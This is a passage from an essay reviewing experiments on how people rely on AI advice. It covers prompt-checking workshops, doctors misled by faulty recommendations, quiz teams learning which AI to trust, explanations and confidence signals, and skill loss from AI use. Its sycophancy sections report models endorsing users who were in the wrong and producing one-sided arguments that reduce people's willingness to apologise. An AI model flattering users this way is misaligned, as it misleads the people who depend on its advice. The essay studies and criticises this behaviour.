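Lessons seem to work better when people practise something specific. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a given prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

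The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the defective prompts without changing them, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who hadn't attended. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They accepted good prompts about as often as the others did, so they had not become more suspicious of prompts in general. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

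Whole classes were placed in the workshop group or the comparison group according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. The workshop taught pupils to notice when a question was incomplete or a reply inadequate, but Clerc and colleagues did not test whether pupils could catch a complete, fluent answer that was false. Still, asking a complete question is part of what Dakan and Feller call description, which holds up better than discernment when an AI is far more capable than the person using it.

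*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people can learn to get more independent advice from an AI that tends to agree with them. In each of four survival scenarios, 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by importance on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They completed two scenarios before the training and two after it. In the training, everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. A second video then gave 28 of them five general tips on writing prompts, and gave the other 32 five tips aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

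People who began with worse rankings got worse advice. First rankings included an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' choices, and the more of these wrong items a person included, the more the AI recommended. After the sycophancy training, the odds that the AI would put a wrong item in exactly the position where the user had put it were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. But the AI repeated just as many of the users' wrong items somewhere in its list, and the users' final rankings were no better than those of people who got the general tips.

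Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of this copying occurs because a language model is more likely to repeat whatever is already in the conversation. The user's mistakes may therefore come back even if the AI has no tendency to please. If so, telling the AI to be critical will help less than keeping one's own answer out of the conversation. The treasurer can still follow the advice to record a view first, as long as it is written in a notebook and not pasted into the chat.

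### Trained doctors and faulty advice

The longest training in these trials was a 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist in Lahore, and colleagues, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed the course. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

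Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The second group's advice was wrong in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the second group scored about 28 points lower on average when the advice was wrong.

Everyone in this trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. The 14-point difference is also hard to interpret because no group worked without AI. LUMS, Qazi's university, reports an earlier trial in which 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. If AI helped by a similar amount in the later trial, some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of that help in the faulty cases rather than harm from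 believing the errors.

### Learning from results

People who find out which answers were right have a better chance of learning when to rely on an AI. Berger and colleagues suspected this after comparing experiments with and without feedback. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed such learning in two quiz tournaments. The 23 experienced human players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16, which they knew only by nicknames such as Magicarp. On the first type of question, an AI could answer for the team unless the team had muted it. On the second type, the human players agreed on an answer, saw their two AI teammates' answers and reasons, and then chose a final answer.

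On the second type of question, the human players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random and 81.7% for the final answers. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe, but never used their own knowledge, would have scored 77.6%. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI have different weaknesses, so the setting favoured teamwork.

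The teams improved as the tournaments went on. When their AI teammates disagreed and one was right, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%, and the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. At least part of what they learned was which AIs to trust. In the in-person tournament, the order in which teams drafted the AIs matched the AIs' actual performance fairly closely. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because each round had its own theme and no team played without feedback.

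They were slower to act on a bad teammate. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have otherwise, and overall the teams captured 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they chose the best moment only 9% of the time and usually muted the AI late, after it had already lost them points.

Quiz teams of middling ability came closest to relying on AI the right amount, while a strong team relied on it too little and a weak one too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring, where experienced tutors were more likely to reject good suggestions and people recruited online were more likely to accept bad ones. People who know a subject are more likely to catch an error, but they are also more confident in their own mistakes. In the quizzes, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other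 had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

What people learn from feedback also depends on which cases they see. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants judged 21 cases and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. Their trust fell over one series of cases and held fairly steady over another. Peters and Scharlau found that people lost trust as the AI's advice got worse and did not fully regain it when the advice improved. Similarly, a user who had bad experiences with an AI system two years ago may trust its successor too little.

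### When nobody reveals the right answer

The quiz players learned the right answer within minutes, but the treasurer will learn about her heat pumps over several winters and will never learn about some parts of the plan. Users in her position get some feedback because they look into answers that seem wrong to them, but this feedback is biased.

The checker who doubts 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones might investigate every answer she doubts. Given 100 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would investigate about ten and find six errors. She would never learn of the other four because she didn't doubt them. She would conclude that she catches every mistake and that the AI is wrong 6% of the time, rather than 10%, and more experience of this kind would only make her more certain.

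She can correct the bias by also checking a random sample of the answers that seemed right. If she checks 20 of them, she has about a 60% chance of finding at least one error she had missed. Finding errors takes much longer with a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she learns the truth about one answer in ten, chosen at random, she will discover one error for every thousand answers she receives. She may learn from this that the AI is very reliable, but she won't learn which kinds of answer to doubt.

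She could also practise on questions in the same field whose answers an engineer already knows. This would give her quick feedback, but the practice questions would need to be as hard as her own. However, the questions she most needs help with may be ones that nobody available to her can answer. Feedback can therefore teach people a lot about an AI that knows more than they do if someone or something else can supply the answers, but much less about an AI that knows more than anyone they could ask.

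### Slowing people down

People may accept bad advice from an AI because they don't stop to think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of making them stop, which they called cognitive forcing. People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, or wait for its advice, or click to ask for it. According to a review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), *When AI performs, what remains?*, the added friction reduced over-reliance, but users liked it less. This is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

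Thinking harder can only help people who have some way of reaching the right answer. It helps a doctor who would have noticed the error on a second look more than it helps the treasurer, who can't tell whether a heat-loss figure is right however long they look at it. Giving people a stronger reason to try has the same limit. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong about the questions. People were right 27% of the time without the AI and 9% of the time with it, or 16% with it if the researchers paid them for accuracy.

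### Explanations and expressions of doubt

Explanations seem likely to help people judge an AI's advice, since they give the user something to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested them with an AI that based its advice on more than one kind of data. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw what each kind of data suggested, an explanation, or both. The share of decisions in which people rightly accepted or rejected the advice rose from 61.8% with the advice alone to 66.9% with both additions, which looks like a modest success. Readers can use the published percentages to separate the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

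| | Overall advice only | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68% | 77% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 36% |
| All decisions that were right | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw more information accepted more of the advice, including the bad advice. This helped them because the AI was right 75% of the time, though someone who accepted all the advice would have made more right decisions than either group. The same explanations would have done harm if the AI had usually been wrong. The Estonian pupils, by contrast, became readier to object. Neither they nor the people who saw more information got noticeably better at telling when the AI was right.

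One problem is that people look for the wrong things in an explanation. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations in their tournaments. The best signs that an AI was right were that it had understood the question and that its reasoning was coherent. The players were more influenced by whether the explanation contained quotations and resembled the wording of the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on specific evidence from the question, ranked high both as a sign of a right answer and as an influence on the players. Users can practise looking for such evidence. The treasurer, for example, could check whether a heat-loss figure refers to the flat's actual wall thickness and window sizes.

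An AI can also say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. This approach depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right, which it wasn't in the quiz tournaments. When players and AI disagreed, going by the AI's stated confidence did little better than tossing a coin.

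The most encouraging result comes from warning physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the team's earlier design with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw only the model's recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light. Each score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians in this second group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

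Unlike a general warning, the lights show the physician which answers to recheck. They may work less well outside the trial. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, similar models are more likely to share it and give it a green light. A fairer test would use mistakes the AI made on its own.

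### An AI that takes the user's side

Unlike the errors discussed so far, sycophancy makes an AI's advice depend on who is asking and what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

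The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some were given a sycophantic AI, which tended to endorse their behaviour about as often as commercial systems do, and the others were given one that did not. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply. The effect was much the same whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and whether people thought it came from an AI or a person.

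In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or how to revise an estimate given new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic.

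The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic, producing 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. The gap would have widened if the sycophancy had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected it to widen.

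People can move closer together without making better decisions. In the tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary AI were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, a small improvement. In the other tasks, such as deciding how much to give away, nobody can say whether the change was for the better. People became more confident in both kinds of task.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. Flattering advice could be worse than frank advice and still be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's third group supports this, since people with the more sycophantic AI moved less towards each other than people with the ordinary one, though no further apart than people without AI.

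The subject of the conversation also matters. Someone deciding how to invest can learn a relevant fact from an AI that also compliments them, but someone who has quarrelled with their sister may mostly need to hear her side, which a sycophantic AI is likely to leave out. Neither study tested both kinds of question with the same people and the same AI, so how much the subject contributes is still a guess.

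They also differ on what users want. Cheng and colleagues worry that companies will make their models more flattering because people prefer it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The sycophantic one was much more sycophantic than products on the market, so perhaps people like some flattery but not that much. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

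### Making use of a biased adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann think people cope with sycophancy by allowing for it. Suppose an AI endorses 95% of sound plans but also 60% of unsound ones, and that half of all plans are sound. Its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is sound only from 50% to 61%. Its objection is much more informative, since 89% of the plans it objects to are unsound. A user who knows this will give little weight to praise and take criticism seriously, and can learn something from either.

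The danger is to a user who doesn't know how often the AI endorses unsound plans. If she believes that it endorses only 20% of them, she will think an endorsed plan has an 83% chance of being sound. Some evidence suggests that people learn to adjust with experience, since those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and nobody in the experiment was trained to discount praise. This would be simple to teach, because the treasurer doesn't have to understand heat pumps to know that "excellent plan" means little from an assistant that calls most plans excellent.

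### What developers say they want

Developers have begun to state how their models should handle such problems. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. The test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also has a rule against sycophancy.

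These are aims, and publishing them does not show that they affect users. The sycophancy studies address one part of these aims, because they measure how models respond and what people decide after one conversation. To test the rest, researchers would have to follow users of differently trained models for months and find out who still checks answers, who can still work alone and who would endorse their own reliance if asked. Anthropic's test is also hard for a model to apply, because people may endorse a kind of reliance today and regret it years later.

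### Who should do the work

The burden could fall mainly on users or on the people who build and deploy AI. Haritz and colleagues make the case for educating users. They argue that people will either blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if none of its users understand it. They also point out that little current teaching aims at understanding. In a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, nearly 60% of those on its most common type went no further than pressing buttons, using a finished model or using one without noticing it. People also keep their education when they change products. And only users can supply some of the necessary knowledge, such as what they want and what would count as a disaster.

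Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance should be a central part of developing language models. They attribute much of the problem to the models, which write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, tend to agree with the user, and cannot reliably express uncertainty. Users also have limited time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers had the training to check the citations but did not. Unlike training, a change to a widely used model reaches everyone who uses it, including people who will never take a course.

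The disagreement is largely about whether people can learn to recognise errors in work they could not have done themselves. The trials provide little evidence that general lessons about AI teach this skill. The lessons that did help taught people to ask fuller questions and follow them up, which users can do however much more capable the AI is. Changing the display produced the best result for finding errors, among doctors who had already had 20 hours of training. These results suggest that designers should take on more of the responsibility for pointing out doubtful answers, and that users should concentrate on the purpose of the task and on what the AI has not been told.

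But designers have interests of their own, so somebody has to check their traffic lights too. Institutions are naturally suited to this. A hospital can test an AI on its own past cases before letting doctors use it, and the cooperative can require an engineer to approve any heating plan above a certain cost. Neither check depends on every doctor or treasurer being an expert on AI.

As adopted, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide AI systems or use them professionally to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes an awareness of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. The article has applied since February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy training.

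A company could satisfy a duty of this kind with a short text like the one the Estonian pupils read. Its staff might then feel better informed and reject more good advice than before. The company would find this out only if it tested them on both right and wrong answers.

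## Learning experiments: what people can do once the AI is removed

People usually learn to catch mistakes in work by doing it themselves, as the treasurer did with cash-flow models, so an AI that does the work for them takes away the practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over a failing plant is harder than running a healthy one, and the operator no longer gets regular practice. Bainbridge pointed out that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would almost never have to step in.

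People may lose a skill through disuse, as a study of colonoscopies suggests some experienced doctors did, or never acquire it if they are still in training. A 2026 article on medical education, cited by Riva and colleagues, calls these deskilling and never-skilling. Most of the experiments are about never-skilling, because researchers can teach people something new in an hour but might have to wait years for an expert to forget a skill.

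### Why practice results can mislead

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later or in a new situation. A change that improves one can harm the other. In an experiment by Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007), students practised calculating the volumes of four unusual solids. Those who practised one solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, and those who practised the four in mixed order got 60%. On new problems a week later, the first group got 20% right and the second got 63%. The test required students to work out which formula to use, which the first group had never had to do in practice.

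An AI assistant can do every step of a problem, including choosing the formula, so a pupil can copy a correct solution without remembering or deciding anything. To find out what learners have gained, researchers have to test them without the AI and compare their results with those of people who answered the same questions but never had it.

### Losses in mathematics, programming and reading

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. The team's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that all the pupils had their notes and textbook while they worked on practice problems. Some, chosen at random, could also chat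 with GPT-4, and others had a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. The pupils then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to pupils who had no AI.

| | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | About the same |

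A pupil who would have scored 60 out of 100 on the test after practising without AI would have scored about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Pupils who used the hint-giving tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but scored about the same on the test. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked the pupils without AI last, but neither of the other groups beat them on the test. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with hints for each problem, so the experiment can't show how much of its advantage over the ordinary chatbot came from this better information and how much from withholding answers.

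*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning on the job. In the experiment, 52 experienced programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing the entire solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, worth 27 points, without AI. The AI group averaged about 50% and the others about 65%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67%, but the groups differed by 4.15 points, or about 15 percentage points.

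The AI did not save much time either. People finished in about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, a difference that may be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI failed to complete the second task. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

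Neither study shows how quickly such a loss can appear. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 people in total. One group worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given the AI each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions, which they could skip.

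| | Solved, never had AI | Solved, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered a failed attention check, removed 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it, so the group without AI had fewer weak members left. In the second experiment, they chose whom to keep using a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

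Those who worked without the AI may have done better partly because they had more practice and saw the right solution after each mistake. People do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, but those who lost the AI may also have been less willing to try, since extra skipping could account for up to about half of the shortfall in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels slower and harder after a run of instant answers. Participants could skip questions without losing pay, so people with more at stake might persist longer. The test came immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even an hour.

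### Gains from tutoring and explanation

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class in which students learn by working on problems instead of just listening. Riva and colleagues report that the 194 students learned more in less time with the tutor. Each student took one lesson each way, so differences in student ability could not explain the result. The class was also a demanding comparison, as Miller calls the course "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

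The instructors had designed this tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, and students were tested straight after each lesson. Kestin and colleagues recommend it for introducing difficult material, so that teachers can spend class time on advanced problems, projects and group work. Their result therefore supports using a carefully built tutor as part of a course, but it does not show what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot.

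Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. In each time slot, students in one randomly chosen room could use AI and those in another could not. Everyone then took a short test without AI. A week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them to expect either.

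On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, students who had not had AI scored 50.0%, and those who had scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifteen. Students who had had AI also wrote somewhat better second essays, with similar uncertainty.

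The first result is harder to interpret because students with AI broke the rules more often during the test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted this, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the result from that session is more trustworthy, even though chance could more easily have produced it. Still, AI clearly did not do these students the kind of harm that Bastani and colleagues found.

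### Junior and senior lawyers

The people in these experiments were mostly students or beginners at the task. David Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 law firms, some of whom received an AI assistant for drafting patents. According to Riva and colleagues, the assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. After three months, the lawyers corrected a draft without AI. This time, having had the assistant mainly helped the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, specifies that two outside raters mark each piece without knowing who had AI.

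The juniors did not get measurably worse, so this result is milder than the one from Turkey. But correcting a draft is close to the work of supervising an AI, and the people who improved at it were those who already knew most about patents. This may be because a senior lawyer can see why the assistant's wording is better or worse than her own, while a junior can only see that it looks finished. If so, AI may help people like Bainbridge's former manual operators but do little for those who will replace them.

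Beginners do sometimes keep what they gain. Riva and colleagues also describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The least experienced agents gained most while they had it, and agents as a whole kept part of their improvement when the system went down. An agent could learn a good reply by seeing it repeatedly, because the company had trained the assistant on its best performers' conversations and customers' problems tend to recur. Patent lawyers have less chance to learn this way because they rarely see the same invention twice.

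### What separates the gains from the losses

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026. The Hub's collection held 1,686 papers, and the reviewers counted 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. They conclude that AI is more likely to help people learn when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. In an eight-week trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, for example, teachers built an AI tutor into half of their mathematics lessons and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. In a trial with 6,997 American pupils, an AI tutor added to a mathematics program produced no overall improvement on a delayed test.

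Some of the difference may come from how long people study. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time, so students who spent less of it writing could spend more of it reading. When the time isn't fixed, learners may finish sooner instead. In a Brazilian trial that Walker and colleagues describe, undergraduates with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours to prepare a presentation, and those without it took 5.8. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the pupils who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as the others scored just as well.

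What people ask the AI to do probably matters too. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
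| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while those in the first three rows averaged 33%. Contractor and Reyes saw something similar among their students. The 9% of AI users (about six students) who had the AI write for them handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints.

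These comparisons are observational because people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. This problem can be serious. In the data from Liu and colleagues, the 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had done the problems alone, so the difference must come mainly from who they were, or from chance.

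Stronger evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI. Contractor and Reyes reviewed the first six trials in this table, and Walker and colleagues reviewed the other four.

| Way of using AI | Compared with | Effect on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from teachers, answers withheld (the Turkish trial) | Ordinary chatbot | 0.18 standard deviations higher |
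| A set sequence of prompts | Unguided use | 0.78 higher |
| Written guidance on using the AI | No guidance | 0.22 higher |
| Taking notes as well as using the AI | AI only | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Written guidance, in another trial | No guidance | Less pasting of questions, no better exam scores |
| A tutor that guides the student in stages | ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Encouragement and hints before the answer | Answer and explanation at once | Lower |
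| Own attempt required before AI help | AI help on demand | No clear difference |
| A ten-minute wait for the AI | Immediate access | Lower |
| Access that an algorithm switches on and off | Unrestricted access | Higher, but no better than having no AI |

**Attempting the problem first** is common advice, and Riva and colleagues propose it for people who are still building a skill. These experiments give it surprisingly little support. Requiring an attempt made no clear difference, and making people wait to use AI did harm. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes an experiment in which law students who used AI in the first stage of the work did better later, because it had given them a firmer grasp of the legal rules. The researchers had expected the opposite. A first attempt may help only learners who know enough to make a reasonable one. For example,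 someone with no idea how patents work may gain nothing from spending ten minutes on a patent problem.

**Asking for explanations** has better support, though the evidence is mostly observational. In the trial where immediate answers beat hints, the answers came with explanations, so it does not show that answers alone are enough. **Fading**, in which the AI gives less help as the learner improves, is a well-established teaching principle, but none of the ten trials tested it separately. Overall, these results support methods that keep learners thinking about the material, but not the stricter view that an AI must never give the answer.

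Learners can't rely on their impressions to tell which way they are using AI. In the note-taking trial, pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although they learned least when they used only the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had not had AI how much it would have raised their scores in the second session. They guessed 25.5 points on average, more than six times the actual effect. Learners can get a better idea by trying a similar problem without AI, preferably a few days later.

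### School policy

Some school districts have decided to keep pupils from using AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City, the largest school district in the United States, had banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles, the second largest, had announced a moratorium for all pupils.

There is some evidence for concern about students using AI for homework. Walker and colleagues describe an analysis of 3.2 million records from an online mathematics program. It compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph-based problems that they could not. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on the problems they could paste. In supervised tests, their odds of getting such problems right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The analysis was not a randomised trial, but it covers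 several years of ordinary schoolwork.

A ban in school does not stop pupils from using AI at home. Even among paid adults in an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of those asked to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25% of another group after explicit warnings. A ban would also rule out lessons like those in Sierra Leone. Schools have more control in the classroom, where they can set aside time for practice without AI and test pupils without it. There is little research on young children, because most of the studies took place in universities.

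### Which skills are worth keeping

All these tests measured skills that AI already has. If AI will always be available and always do the work better, it isn't obvious that people need to keep those skills. Hardly anyone can now calculate a square root by hand, and few people miss being able to. Maintaining such a skill also takes time that could be spent on something else. A half-maintained skill can even do harm if it makes someone confident enough to override an AI that is right far more often than they are. Bainbridge's argument also depends on an operator being able to run the plant if necessary. When the gap in capability is wide enough, nobody can take over from the AI, and the only fallback may be to stop or to use a simpler method.

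The case for giving up a skill is strongest when no other skill depends on it. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering the exact commands of a programming language will matter less as AI coding tools spread, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They consider it more important to be able to find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind it, since people need these skills to supervise an AI that writes code. This distinction is reasonable, but it may be hard to maintain, because the group without AI seem to have become better at finding errors by writing code and getting it wrong. Nobody has established how much of the work people have to do themselves to understand it.

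Other skills are worth keeping because later learning depends on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a child cannot go on to algebra without fractions, or to critical reasoning without reading. This holds however good AI becomes, as long as there is some reason to learn the later skills. Children therefore have a stronger reason than adults to practise without AI, because an adult who hands over a task usually knows what they are giving up.

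For working adults, Riva and colleagues suggest deciding which skills to keep by how important each one is to the organisation and how serious its loss would be if the system failed. A hospital needs some doctors who can treat an emergency during a computer failure, whereas the cooperative can wait a week for its cash-flow model. By this test the treasurer could stop building the models, but she would lose the practice that her one reliable check on the report depends on.

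The longest of the experiments followed people for only a few months, so none shows whether she could still find an error after five years. She could easily test this herself by having a colleague plant a mistake in an old model once a year and seeing whether she catches it. If she starts to miss them, she can go back to building some of the models herself. She never learned heat-loss calculation, so she has no skill there to protect, and she has no particular reason to learn it now because she can hire an engineer.

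That solution depends on other people keeping the skill. Riva and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026), in which accurate AI advice leads people to put so much less effort into learning that the general knowledge they all draw on declines. No one has observed this. But a choice that is sensible for one treasurer may not be sensible if everyone makes it, because an engineer who could only ask the same AI the same question could not give her an independent check.

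## The record from chess, Go and mathematics

Chess, Go and mathematics come closest to a very large gap in capability between people and AI. Programs have outplayed the best people in both games for years, and AI systems have more recently solved famous open problems in mathematics. At the top level of chess and Go, nobody knows the right answers, unlike in the learning experiments, where a teacher or researcher had to know them to mark the tests.

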